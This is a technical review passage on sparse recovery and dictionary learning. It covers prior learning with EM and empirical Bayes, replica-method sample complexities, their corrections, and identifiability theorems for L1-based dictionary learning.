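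For Gaussian nonzeros, they found that EM always learned the correct mean and variance, even where recovery failed, and that the AMP threshold was the same as with a known prior. In one test with 12,000 coefficients, density 0.25, mean 1 and variance 0.5, EM started from density 0.05 and mean 0. In another, which included measurement noise, it started with an assumed variance a million times too small.

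Throughout their review, Zdeborová and Krzakala assume the milder case, where the estimator has the correct functional form and lacks only the parameter values. If the form is wrong, EM finds the best Gaussian substitute. That substitute is poor when the nonzeros are +1 and −1, and the 2011 paper reports almost no improvement over L1 minimization in that case.

### Estimating the whole prior, or only the denoiser

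Empirical Bayes, which Robbins introduced in the 1950s, estimates the prior from the data without necessarily assuming its shape. For separate readings with Gaussian noise of variance v, the posterior mean given a reading r is r + v × d/dr ln p(r), where p is the density of the readings. It can therefore be computed from estimates of p and its slope, without specifying a prior.

The linear model is harder because each measurement mixes all the coefficients, so there are no separate readings of them at the start. AMP's first pass supplies approximate readings, each equal to x_i plus noise of known variance. The density rho can be estimated from the moments of these readings. For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, rho equals three times the squared second moment of x divided by its fourth moment. In the running example the fourth moment is 0.3, and its estimate from 1,000 first-pass readings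 has a standard error of about 0.15. A moment estimate of rho is therefore crude at this size, but good enough to start EM.

Recent work aims to prove results about empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the prior from the data. *Empirical Bayes linear regression in high dimensions* (2026) reports that rigorous theory for the linear model is still limited and that most methods maximize the likelihood of the data over both the prior and an approximation to the posterior. It develops a method of moments instead. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) analyses a likelihood method for priors with finitely many unknown parameters. The method replaces the intractable likelihood with a mean-field approximation, which treats the coefficients as independent under the posterior, and then uses the fitted prior for inference on single coefficients.

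A fully Bayesian alternative puts a distribution on the density instead of choosing one. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* uses a prior that draws the number of nonzeros, then their positions, then their values. In 2014, the paper described fully Bayesian computation as infeasible for truly high-dimensional problems.

It is also possible to skip the prior and tune the denoiser directly. For any continuous denoiser eta, integration by parts over the Gaussian noise gives

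    Avg[(eta(r) − x)²] = Avg[(eta(r) − r)²] + 2v × Avg[eta'(r)] − v

The right-hand side does not contain x. This is Stein's unbiased risk estimate, and minimizing it over a family of denoisers selects the best one from the readings alone. The same identity gave R(v, kappa) for soft thresholding in the LASSO calculation. In the scalar example with 1,000 readings, the estimate at the best threshold has a standard error of about 0.002, and the true error is 0.0109. Neighbouring thresholds share much of this fluctuation, so it affects their ranking less than their estimated errors.

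The gain comes from applying the estimate to a richer family of functions. In this example, firm thresholding with well-chosen cutoffs closes about 90 percent of the gap between the best soft threshold and the posterior mean, with no assumption about the distribution of the nonzeros. The estimate is not valid for hard thresholding, because the formula omits the contribution of the jump at the threshold.

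### The case for L1

The best argument for the L1 penalty is that its guarantee holds for every signal of a given density, even if the signal's nonzeros span ten orders of magnitude. The user need not supply the density, the scale or a starting point, and a convex solver cannot diverge.

The guarantee is also close to the best one available. The L1 threshold equals the worst-case risk of soft thresholding, and at density 0.1 the denoiser with the smallest worst-case risk (the minimax rule) lowers it by only 8 percent. A user who wants protection against every distribution of nonzero values therefore loses little by choosing L1, and cannot also get the much lower threshold that AMP reaches on Gaussian nonzeros.

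This argument assumes that the user must choose one method in advance, which isn't necessary without noise. If the nonzero values are continuous, counting the nonzeros in a solution is enough to verify it, so the user can run AMP with a learned prior and turn to L1 minimization if the check fails. This takes more computing time. With noise, this check isn't available, but the user can still compare denoisers, including soft thresholding, by applying the risk estimate above to the data in hand.

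The case for the minimax approach is stronger when there is little data for estimating the prior. Doing so requires many coefficients that share one distribution, and AMP's effective observations are Gaussian only for large random dictionaries. With only a few dozen coefficients, or with strongly correlated dictionary columns, a fitted prior may be badly wrong and AMP may not converge.

### The gap that remains after learning

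When the nonzeros are Gaussian, learning the prior barely worsens recovery in large systems, so the advantage over L1 is as large as with a known prior, with or without noise. In a code with 100 nonzeros, the number of nonzeros varies by about 10 percent by chance, far less than the factor-of-two errors in density that raised the scalar error by 4 to 6 percent.

When the nonzeros are +1 and −1, even a method that learns the whole distribution saves only about 10 percent, and a method restricted to a Gaussian shape may gain nothing. L1's disadvantage therefore depends more on the signal than on whether the user knew the prior beforehand.

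Learning the prior does not shrink the hard region, which for the Gaussian signal lies between 101 and 208 measurements. The noiseless theorem shows that the data determine the code in this region even when the assumed prior is wrong, so the obstacle is computation.

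## Learning the dictionary with the true prior: Bayes-optimal sample complexity

If the dictionary D is unknown, a single vector y gives no information about its code, because a dictionary with a column proportional to y could represent it with one nonzero coefficient. Learning D requires many vectors generated from it. The sample complexity is the smallest number of vectors that determines D and the codes X, apart from the order and signs of the columns. Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, calculated it for a learner who knows the true prior. For M = 500, N = 1,000 and density 0.2, they found that about 1,670 vectors are enough in principle and that a fast algorithm might need about 3,840. The first number agrees with a simple count of equations and unknowns, but the second depends on an approximation that later work found to be inexact.

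### Counting equations and unknowns

Without noise, P vectors give MP equations. The unknowns are the MN entries of the dictionary and about rho NP nonzero coefficients. The positions of the nonzeros are discrete and add no continuous unknowns. There are at least as many equations as unknowns if

    MP ≥ MN + rho NP,   that is,   gamma ≥ alpha / (alpha − rho)

In the running example (density 0.1), each vector supplies 500 equations, and about 100 of them are needed to determine its own nonzero values. The remaining 400 can be used to determine the 500,000 dictionary entries, so learning takes at least 1,250 vectors. At density 0.2, only 300 equations per vector remain, and the minimum rises to 1,667. As rho approaches alpha, the number remaining falls to zero and the bound diverges.

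No method can recover the dictionary when gamma is below this bound, even with unlimited computing time. There are then fewer equations than unknowns, so the true pair (D, X) belongs to a continuous family of pairs that have the same nonzero positions and produce the same Y. The bound does not show that the data suffice once gamma exceeds it.

Earlier guarantees required far more data. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, cited by Sakata and Kabashima, proved that the dictionary is unique when P exceeds (k + 1) times the number of ways to choose k positions out of N, where k is the number of nonzeros per code. In the running example, this is more than 10^141 vectors. A later result by Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein needs on the order of NM vectors, or 500,000 here, but it applies only when k ln M is at most of order sqrt(N). In the running example, k ln M is about 620 and sqrt(N) is about 32.

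### The planted model and its estimator

Sakata and Kabashima draw a dictionary D and a sparse X at random, form Y from their product without noise, and ask how well a learner who sees only Y can recover both. This model is called planted because the data are generated from a known D and X. Each column of D has a fixed length and a random direction, and the entries of X are Bernoulli–Gaussian. A typical entry of D has size one and Y = DX/sqrt(N), which matches the scaling used so far.

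The fixed length prevents a column from being stretched while its coefficients shrink to compensate. Requiring each column's entries to have a positive sum fixes its sign, and sorting the columns by that sum, largest first, fixes their order.

The best estimate of X is then its posterior mean. For D, the learner must report columns of the correct length, and the squared error of such a column depends only on its inner product with the true one. The best estimate of each column is therefore its posterior mean, rescaled to the correct length. A learner with no information about a column reports a random direction, with an average error of 2 per entry. An all-zero column would have an error of 1, but the length constraint rules it out.

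Ordering the columns by their sums works only if the learner knows D almost exactly. With M = 500, the sums of 1,000 columns are mostly between 0 and 50, so neighbouring sums differ by a few hundredths. If the posterior variance of each dictionary entry were 0.07, the uncertainty in a sum would be about 6, and a column could be misplaced by a couple of hundred positions. Averaging over the possible orderings would blur the estimate even if the learner knew every column well.

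Semerjian (2025), in *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems*, recommends measuring the error after choosing the permutation and signs that best match the truth. But the optimal estimator for this error is usually no longer a posterior mean and has no explicit formula. In most inference problems with a symmetry, the number of equivalent answers stays fixed as the system grows, but in dictionary learning it is N! × 2^N. Semerjian suggests that such symmetries may be one source of the difficulties with large dictionaries.

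### The replica equations

Two overlaps summarize what the learner knows. The overlap q_D is 0 if the learner knows nothing about the dictionary and 1 if the learner knows it exactly. Similarly, q_X is 0 if the learner knows nothing about the codes and rho if the learner knows them exactly. The error per dictionary entry is 2 − 2 sqrt(q_D), and the error per coefficient is rho − q_X.

Sakata and Kabashima derive equations for the overlaps with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. Written as noise levels, the equations extend the decoupling argument to both factors. Each coefficient behaves like a single reading with noise variance v, and each dictionary entry like one with noise variance v_D:

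    v   = (rho − q_D q_X) / (alpha q_D),     q_X = rho − mmse(v)
    v_D = (rho − q_D q_X) / (gamma q_X),     q_D = 1 / (1 + v_D)

The numerator is the part of the variance of an entry of Y that the current estimates do not explain. Alpha appears in the first line because each coefficient enters M measurements, and gamma appears in the second because each dictionary entry enters P measurements. Setting q_D = 1 gives v = E/alpha, the formula for a known dictionary.

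The equations have three kinds of solution:

- **Failure:** q_D = q_X = 0, so the learner has learned nothing.
- **Success:** q_D = 1 and q_X = rho, so the learner has recovered everything.
- **Middle:** Both overlaps are positive but below their maximum.

We can find all of them by eliminating q_D and v_D, which leaves

    gamma = alpha v rho² / [ q_X (alpha v + q_X) (alpha v − mmse(v)) ]

Each value of v gives one solution and the sample ratio at which it occurs. For alpha = 0.5 and rho = 0.2, numerical integration gives:

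| Noise v in the coefficient readings | Sample ratio gamma | Overlap q_D | Error per dictionary entry | Error per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (failure) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.157 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.02 | 3.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Limit at 0 (success) | 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Three sample ratios

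The success solution exists for gamma above alpha/(alpha − rho) = 1.667, the value that counting gives. Its free entropy shows why it is then the correct answer. If tau is the variance of a vanishingly small noise, the free entropy contains the term

    (g/2) ln(1/tau),   with   g N² = MP − rho NP − MN

So g N² is the number of equations minus the number of unknowns. When it is positive, the free entropy of the success solution diverges as tau goes to zero, while that of the other solutions stays finite. This is the same spike-counting argument as for a known dictionary, except that some of the equations are now needed to determine the dictionary entries. Sakata and Kabashima conclude that the sample complexity is N × alpha/(alpha − rho) whenever alpha exceeds rho.

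The failure solution is stable up to gamma = 1/alpha = 2.0, regardless of the density. When the overlaps are small, each iteration of the equations multiplies q_D by alpha × gamma, so q_D shrinks to zero if this product is below one and grows if it is above one.

At sample ratios between 2.0 and 3.841, a learner that starts with almost no information ends at the middle solution. At a ratio of about 3, its overlap with the true dictionary would be about 0.68. The success solution has a much higher free entropy, but the unstable solution in the fifth row implies that a learner reaches it only from an initial overlap of roughly 0.98 or more. Above 3.841 the middle solution disappears and only the success solution remains. Sakata and Kabashima suggest that belief propagation, the family of algorithms that includes AMP, could then learn the dictionary in polynomial time.

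The last of these ratios depends strongly on density. The table lists all three for alpha = 0.5, with the last column computed from the formula for gamma, apart from the 3.84 that Sakata and Kabashima report:

| Density | Learnable in principle | Failure becomes unstable | Only success remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 3.84 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.0 | about 28 |
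| 0.4 | 5.00 | 2.0 | never |

At density 0.1 the middle solution vanishes almost as soon as the failure solution becomes unstable. At 0.3 it persists until there are 28 vectors per dictionary column. Sakata and Kabashima found that the ratio diverges at a density of 0.317.

The divergence comes from the last factor in the formula, alpha v − mmse(v). If this factor is zero at some v, the middle solution exists for any number of samples. This happens when alpha is at or below the maximum of mmse(v)/v, which is the AMP threshold for a known dictionary. At densities above 0.317, AMP would get stuck even if D were known exactly, so more samples would not help.

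### Assuming the wrong density

Sakata and Kabashima also tested learners that assume a density 0.8 or 1.5 times the true value of 0.2. Among the solutions with imperfect recovery, the learner with the correct density had the smallest error for both D and X at every sample ratio. The success solution, which has zero error, was the same for all three learners.

A wrong density does not prevent exact recovery with a known dictionary either, for the same reason. These tests varied only the density and kept the nonzero values Gaussian.

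### Noise, calibration and other factorization problems

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, extended the theory to a noisy product of any two random matrices with independent entries, where the noise acts on each entry separately. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2014. For Gaussian noise of variance Delta, the only change to the two noise formulas above is that Delta is added to each numerator:

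    v   = (Delta + rho − q_D q_X) / (alpha q_D)
    v_D = (Delta + rho − q_D q_X) / (gamma q_X)

They derived an AMP algorithm for the two matrices, and analyzing its iterations by hand gave the same equations as the replica method. Iterating these equations from a tiny overlap with the truth gives the error that AMP should reach, and iterating them from the truth shows whether there is another solution with a smaller error. If there is, the free entropy determines which solution is Bayes-optimal, as it does with a known dictionary.

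The same equations cover blind calibration, in which the measurement matrix is known only roughly. Each known entry is the true entry plus Gaussian noise with eta times the entry's variance, rescaled to the original variance. At eta = 0 this is ordinary compressed sensing, and as eta goes to infinity it becomes dictionary learning. With eta = 1, the learner starts from q_D = 0.5, so it avoids the failure solution. Kabashima and colleagues also applied the theory to low-rank matrix completion and to robust principal component analysis, in which large errors corrupt some of the entries.

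They described their results as conjectures and took the agreement between the algorithmic and replica derivations as a first check. The check turned out to be weak because both derivations neglect the same correlations.

### The correlations that the equations neglect

The derivations treat the entries of DX as independent Gaussian variables. Each entry is nearly Gaussian because it is a sum of N small terms. With a known dictionary and a single code, the entries are also independent once we average over the random D. With P codes, however, two entries in the same row of DX depend on the same row of D, and their correlation is the normalized inner product of the two codes, typically about 1/sqrt(N).

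Correlations of that size are individually small, but there are so many that their combined effect matters. Treating correlated Gaussian variables as independent changes the log-probability by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared correlations. Here there are M rows with about P²/2 pairs each, and each pair contributes about 1/N, so the total is proportional to MP²/N. When M and P grow in proportion to N, this is of order N², the same as the free entropy itself. If the number of dictionary columns stayed fixed, the problem would be low-rank factorization, for which the theory is rigorous.

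Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*. Three of them, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, had also worked on the 2016 paper, and they write that they had known about the flaw since 2017. The 2021 paper multiplies the interaction between the unknowns by a parameter, expands the free entropy in powers of that parameter, and sets the parameter to one at the end. Keeping terms up to second order gives exactly the 2016 equations.

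The next terms do not vanish for large N. Maillard and colleagues showed this first for a symmetric version of the problem,

    Y = U Uᵀ / sqrt(N) + noise

where U is an unknown M by N matrix. The third-order term multiplies the residuals for rows 1 and 2, rows 2 and 3, and rows 3 and 1, and sums over all triples of rows. If the entries of U Uᵀ were independent, these products would have random signs and cancel. Because the entries come from a product of matrices, the average is slightly positive for every triple, and the sum is as large as the terms that the theory keeps. For Y = D X the first missing terms appear at fourth order.

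One test of the expansion was denoising, where the goal is to estimate the product U Uᵀ rather than U itself. When U and the noise are Gaussian, integrals over all rotations of a matrix give an exact answer. An existing algorithm, the rotationally invariant estimator (RIE), keeps the eigenvectors of Y and corrects its eigenvalues. On matrices with M = 3,000, the RIE's error agreed with the exact answer.

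In this test, the 2016 equations treat each entry of the product as a separate number, so an entry with variance one has an error of Delta/(1 + Delta), which is higher than the true minimum. The gap is small when M is much smaller than N and grows with M/N. Adding the third-order term improved the estimate considerably at small M/N but did not give the exact answer.

A dense Gaussian code shows the problem without any matrix integrals. If the entries of D and X are Gaussian, multiplying D on the right by a rotation and X on the left by its inverse changes neither Y nor the prior, so no estimator can identify the true columns from Y. But at density 1 and alpha = 0.5, the replica equations give a dictionary overlap of 0.57 at gamma = 4.6. The overlap becomes positive above gamma = 1/alpha, the same value at which the failure solution becomes unstable for sparse codes.

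### Which predictions survive

The counting bound does not depend on replicas, so it remains a valid lower limit on the number of samples. The claim that the data suffice above this bound is less certain because it comes from the replica calculation. But that claim depends on a term that diverges because there are more equations than unknowns, and the neglected correlations could overturn it only by producing a competing divergence. A sample complexity of N × alpha/(alpha − rho) is therefore plausible but unproven. According to *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025), the earlier results show that a number of samples proportional to N is enough.

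A similar problem that has been solved supports the counting argument. In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) studied a network with d inputs, m hidden units and Gaussian weights, which sums the squares of its hidden units' outputs. Learning this network amounts to learning a symmetric d by d matrix of rank m, which has about dm − m²/2 free parameters when m is at most d. They found that without noise, the error falls to zero at exactly this number of samples. They also found an algorithm that reaches the Bayes-optimal error at every sample size, so the problem has no hard region. However, the network's output depends only on the product of the weight matrix with its transpose, and dictionary learning requires the factors themselves.

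The limiting density of 0.317 is also the AMP threshold for a known dictionary, where state evolution is exact. This independently supports it as a limit on recovering the codes with AMP. It is not a limit on learning the dictionary, since another method might learn D from many vectors without recovering their codes.

The ratios 2.0 and 3.841 do not have this kind of support. The first is the same for Gaussian codes, where it is certainly wrong, and the second comes from the same approximate equations. The errors of the middle solution are also approximate. Maillard and colleagues add that the 2016 state evolution does not describe the algorithm's behavior on large matrices, and that other AMP algorithms for matrix factorization rely on the same approximation. Such an algorithm may still find good dictionaries in practice, but we cannot use the equations to determine how many samples it needs.

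### What the corrected theory covers so far

Barbier and Macris (2021), in *Statistical limits of dictionary learning*, replaced the overlap numbers with distributions. The overlap between two copies of the unknown matrix is itself a large matrix, and Barbier and Macris assume replica symmetry for the distribution of its eigenvalues or singular values. Integrals over rotations then reduce the roughly N² unknown entries to about N eigenvalues. This gives a formula for the mutual information and the reconstruction errors, including for the rectangular problem Y = D X with Gaussian noise. They believe the formula is exact and checked it analytically in a special case, but they did not solve it, so it does not yet give a sample complexity for sparse codes.

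The expansion of Maillard and colleagues is closer to an algorithm and allows other kinds of noise. They conjecture that the full series is exact, but they computed only its first few terms. An earlier attempt to repair the replica calculation, in Christian Schmidt's 2018 doctoral thesis, also failed to give an exact solution. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes Schmidt's attempt and that of Barbier and Macris as promising but "quantitatively inaccurate or non-computable".

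The most detailed results for a non-Gaussian prior are in Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*. They study the symmetric model, in which the data are U Uᵀ plus Gaussian noise, and the entries of U are independent but need not be Gaussian. Their Monte Carlo simulations suggest two phases separated by a critical signal strength:

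- Below it, the RIE is Bayes-optimal even though it ignores the distribution of the entries of U. Knowing that U is sparse, for example, does not help, and no method can recover U itself.
- Above it, an estimator that uses the prior can denoise better than the RIE, and recovering U becomes possible up to the unavoidable ambiguities. They report that doing so is algorithmically hard.

Their theory uses mean-field equations above the transition, where they conjecture that these are exact, and the Gaussian result where the equations fail. This combination matches the simulations once they account for the finite size of the matrices. An earlier replica approach gives the same mean-field equations, so the simple replica calculation may be correct in part of the phase diagram, which makes its failures elsewhere harder to spot.

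If dictionary learning behaves the same way, the sparse prior would be useless until the signal is strong enough, and recovering the factors from their product would be the hard step. That would be less favourable than the 2013 prediction, in which a fast algorithm succeeds with a modest number of extra samples. But the symmetric model has only one unknown factor, and more data in that model strengthens the signal instead of adding vectors. The hardness result also comes from simulations and does not rule out every polynomial-time algorithm.

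Some evidence suggests that the transition is not special to this model. The 2025 study of wide neural networks finds a phase in which the accuracy does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights, then a phase in which individual hidden units align with the true ones. It attributes both transitions to the same mechanism, which arises when the rank of the unknown matrix grows with its dimension.

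In January 2025, Semerjian called the original solution incorrect and the current understanding of this regime "not satisfactory". *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) still describes matrix denoising in this regime as largely open outside the rotationally invariant case. Denoising is easier than dictionary learning because it does not require separating the product into D and X.

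## Learning the dictionary with a sparsity penalty

In practice, most people who learn a dictionary choose D and X together so that their product fits Y and X is sparse, rather than computing a posterior. They measure sparsity by either the number of nonzeros (L0) or the L1 norm. Physicists have analyzed the L0 version with a replica calculation. For the L1 version, an elementary argument sets a limit, and there are theorems that mostly concern the neighbourhood of the true dictionary.

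### Least squares with a fixed number of nonzeros

Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, studied the problem

    minimize  ||Y − D X||²   with theta × N P nonzeros in X and ||D||² fixed

where theta is the density that the learner assumes. The data come from a planted pair of density rho without noise. The true pair therefore has a misfit of zero, and the learner can reach it if theta is at least rho. Learning fails if wrong pairs fit equally well.

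The replica method again reduces the problem to one coefficient and one Gaussian reading r. Because the constraint is on the number of nonzero coefficients, the estimator applies hard thresholding to r. The constraint also determines the threshold t, since exactly a fraction theta of the readings must exceed t in absolute value.

The calculation depends on the average slope of this estimator, which Sakata and Kabashima call the effective degrees of freedom:

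    theta_eff = theta + t × p(t)

Here p(t) is the density of |r| at the threshold. The first term comes from the coefficients the estimator keeps, which move one for one with their readings. The second comes from readings near the threshold, where a tiny change makes the estimate jump by t. Sakata and Kabashima interpret this term as the combinatorial complexity of deciding which borderline coefficients to keep.

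If the learner knows nothing about the dictionary, the readings carry no information about the code. For theta = 0.1, the threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations of the readings and the jump contributes 0.339, so theta_eff is 0.439. A learner at the true pair has almost no noise in its readings. If theta also equals rho, no readings lie near the threshold, so theta_eff is 0.1.

### The success solution and the counting bound

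Sakata and Kabashima found a success solution and a failure solution, as in the Bayesian calculation, but no middle one. The success solution is locally stable above

    gamma_S = alpha / (alpha − theta_eff)

with theta_eff taken at the true pair. When theta equals rho, this is alpha/(alpha − rho), the same ratio as in Bayes-optimal learning, and 1.25 for the running example.

Sakata and Kabashima checked this ratio numerically by counting the directions in which D and X can change slightly without changing their product. Below 1.25 the number of directions grows like N², and above it only like N. They conclude that exact identification is difficult but the error per entry is negligible. Their constraint fixes only the total size of D, so one column can grow while its coefficients shrink, which alone accounts for N − 1 harmless directions.

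With the sparsity penalty, overestimating the density sharply increases gamma_S. For rho = 0.1 and alpha = 0.5, gamma_S is 1.92 if the learner assumes a density of 0.12, and 3.84 if it assumes 0.15. In the Bayesian calculation, by contrast, the success solution was unchanged when the learner overestimated the density by half.

### Where the value of 255 comes from

At small sample ratios, the failure solution also has zero misfit, so a least-squares learner cannot tell it from the truth. In the replica calculation its misfit becomes positive only above

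    gamma_F = alpha / ( sqrt(alpha) − sqrt(theta_eff) )²

where theta_eff now has its larger, uninformed value. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of equations and unknowns. It is equivalent to

    sqrt(M P) > sqrt(M N) + sqrt(theta_eff × N P)

The left side is the square root of the number of equations. The right side adds the square roots of the number of dictionary entries and the effective number of code unknowns. Ordinary counting would add the numbers themselves, which is a weaker requirement. For alpha = 0.5:

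| Density (theta = rho) | theta_eff without information | Counting bound | Replica value gamma_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.279 | 1.11 | 15.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.439 | 1.25 | 255 |
| 0.12 | 0.490 | 1.32 | about 10,800 |
| 0.20 | 0.650 | 1.67 | never |

In the running example, the learner would need about 255,000 vectors, compared with 1,250 for Bayes-optimal learning. Replacing the density with 0.439 in the ordinary count raises the ratio of vectors to N from 1.25 to about 8, and the square roots then raise it to 255. At density 0.2, the formula gives a finite value only if alpha exceeds 0.65, so with 500 measurements per vector, no number of vectors proportional to N would be enough. Sakata and Kabashima left open how the required number grows in that region.

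These values are probably far too high. As with a known dictionary, the jump in hard thresholding makes the replica-symmetric solution unstable. Sakata and Kabashima say their analysis is probably not exact and speculate that gamma_F is an upper bound on the true critical ratio. They argue that a calculation with broken replica symmetry could only raise the failure solution's misfit, while the success solution's misfit would stay at zero. The success solution would then become the better fit at a smaller gamma.

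Sakata and Kabashima's own later work suggests that the bound is very loose. Without noise, the posterior under the sparse prior concentrates on the exact fits with the fewest nonzeros, and the L0 learner searches for the same fits when theta equals rho. They found in 2013 that this posterior concentrates on the true pair above 1.25. If that is right, no other equally sparse pair fits exactly, and an exhaustive L0 search would also succeed from about 1.25.

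The factor of 200 between the two ratios is therefore a poor measure of how much is lost by imposing the L0 constraint. Both calculations also treat the entries of DX as independent Gaussian variables, which later work found to be inexact. Neither ratio describes a practical algorithm.

### A limit on joint L1 learning

The L1 version of the problem without noise is

    minimize  sum of |X_il|   subject to  Y = D X,  columns of D of fixed length

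As before, fixing the length of D's columns prevents the penalty from being reduced by scaling D up and X down. Because D and X are both unknown in the constraint Y = DX, the problem is no longer convex, so the L1 penalty loses one of its main advantages.

No replica calculation for this problem seems to exist. Kawasumi and Takeda (2023), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning in Sparse Matrix Factorization*, note that earlier papers analysed the transition to perfect recovery for matrix factorization, but not with an L1 penalty. The closest calculation is by Nakanishi-Ohno et al., in *Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis*, where the dictionary is random and fixed. They found that columns chosen by exhaustive search approximate a vector much better than the same number of columns chosen with the L1 norm.

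Joint L1 learning cannot recover the planted pair if L1 minimization with the true dictionary D returns the wrong code for even one vector in Y. We can show this without a replica calculation. The wrong code reproduces the vector and has a smaller L1 norm than the true code, so substituting it while keeping D gives a pair that still fits Y and has a smaller total L1 norm. The planted pair is therefore not the minimum of the joint problem.

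The argument holds for any number of vectors. At alpha = 0.5, L1 minimization with the true dictionary fails above a density of 0.193, the Donoho–Tanner limit. Joint L1 learning therefore cannot recover both D and X exactly at density 0.2, whereas the Bayes-optimal learner can in principle do so from 1,667 vectors when N = 1,000.

The argument does not determine how far the learned dictionary is from the true one. At density 0.2, L1 codes computed with the true dictionary have only small errors, because the L1 transition is continuous and 0.2 is barely past the limit. The learned dictionary might also be close to the true one.

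But the true dictionary is unlikely to be the exact minimum. When L1 minimization fails, its solution generically has M nonzeros per vector, and the smallest achievable sum then varies smoothly with D. Without a kink at the true dictionary, even a slight net slope there moves the minimum away. Nobody seems to have calculated how far it moves.

### Why joint L1 learning also needs more vectors

Below the density limit, the planted pair can still fail to minimize the objective if there are too few vectors, because the learner can memorize the data. It uses N of the vectors, rescaled to the required length, as the columns of D. Each of these vectors then needs one nonzero coefficient, while the other P − N vectors need codes in a dictionary unrelated to the true one.

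In the running example, a true code has an L1 norm of about 80, and a memorized vector costs only about 10. For a vector coded in an unrelated random dictionary, the decoupling equations give a smallest L1 norm of

    N × sqrt( 2 rho × [phi(tau) − tau Phi(−tau)] / tau ),   with  Phi(−tau) = alpha/2

which is about 210. With P = 1,500 vectors, memorizing costs about 10,000 + 500 × 210 = 115,000, against about 120,000 for the true pair. The L1 learner therefore prefers the memorized dictionary, although 1,500 vectors are more than the counting bound requires.

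For large N the memorized vectors cost almost nothing, and the planted pair wins this comparison only above the ratios in the last column:

| Density (alpha = 0.5) | Counting bound | Ratio needed to beat memorization under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| 0.15 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | L1 fails at any ratio |

These are lower limits, since some other wrong dictionary may have an even lower penalty. For the L0 constraint, the same construction stops working exactly at the counting bound. Each of the P − N remaining vectors needs M nonzeros, so the total stays within the allowed rho NP only if gamma is at most alpha/(alpha − rho).

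Kawasumi and Takeda tested a much easier case, with 500 vectors of length 500 and only 20 dictionary columns. Their method approximates the posterior under a Laplace prior and adjusts the prior's rate as it runs. They compared it with a widely used algorithm for sparse principal component analysis, which alternates between LASSO steps for the codes and updates of the dictionary. Their method recovered the matrices more accurately than this algorithm when the true codes were sparser, but it was also given the true noise level. With so few columns, the experiment gives little evidence about dictionaries with more columns than rows.

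### Theorems about the neighbourhood of the true dictionary

Most rigorous work on the L1 problem is about whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective, a property called local identifiability. Recovery requires at least this property, because without it an algorithm that starts at the true dictionary will move away from it.

A square dictionary with orthogonal columns shows why the property can hold. Rotating columns i and j by a small angle e in the plane they span changes the coefficients x_i and x_j to approximately x_i + e x_j and x_j − e x_i. If x_i is zero and x_j is not, the L1 norm grows by e |x_j|. If both are nonzero, the changes have random signs and average out. The objective therefore rises in proportion to e × rho (1 − rho), so the minimum at the true dictionary is sharp.

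Correlated columns weaken this effect. Mixing a little of column j into column i changes the length of column i, and the rescaling that restores it can lower the L1 norm by an amount proportional to their inner product. For large square dictionaries with unit-length columns and Bernoulli–Gaussian codes, comparing the two effects gives the condition

    sqrt( rho × S_j ) < 1 − rho   for every column j

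where S_j is the sum of the squared inner products of column j with the other columns. For a random square dictionary S_j is about 1, so the condition holds for densities below about 0.38.

*Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) proves a sufficient and almost necessary condition for square dictionaries to be locally identifiable. If no two dictionary columns have an inner product larger than mu in size, the codes can have on the order of 1/mu² nonzeros, which matches the form of the condition above. The number of vectors needed is of order N log N. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) goes beyond the neighbourhood of the true dictionary and shows that, for square dictionaries, the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, but it also gives an example in which a different dictionary has a lower L1 norm.

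For dictionaries with more columns than rows, *Sparse and spurious* (2014) shows that, with high probability, the penalized problem has a local minimum near, but not exactly at, the true dictionary. The result allows for noise and for outliers, which are vectors that do not follow the sparse model. It does not conflict with the density limit, which concerns exact recovery of both D and X at the global minimum.

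Most methods alternate between updating the codes and the dictionary, and they reach a given local minimum only if they start close enough to it. Local identifiability therefore does not guarantee that they return the true dictionary, as the 2019 paper points out.

### Global guarantees for modified objectives

Some modified objectives have global guarantees. In *Global Identifiability of $\ell_1$-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, Hu and Huang (2023) minimize the volume of D, which is the absolute value of its determinant, while fixing the L1 norm of each row of X at one. They prove that this recovers the true D and X, up to the usual ambiguities, if the codes are sufficiently spread out.

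In the same small-change calculation, mixing a little of one column into another leaves the determinant unchanged to first order, whatever the angle between them. The gain that correlated columns offer in the usual problem therefore disappears, leaving only the increase in the L1 norm. This fits a remark in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) that the condition on the codes does not involve the dictionary. The paper calls the condition state of the art, though it is sufficient but not necessary.

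Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the idea to dictionaries with more columns than rows. Their objective adds the logarithm of the dictionary's volume to a weighted sum of the L1 norms of the rows of X. For sparse Gaussian codes, they prove global identifiability when the number of vectors exceeds a constant times (N²/M) log(N²/M). In the running example, this threshold is about 15,000 times the constant.

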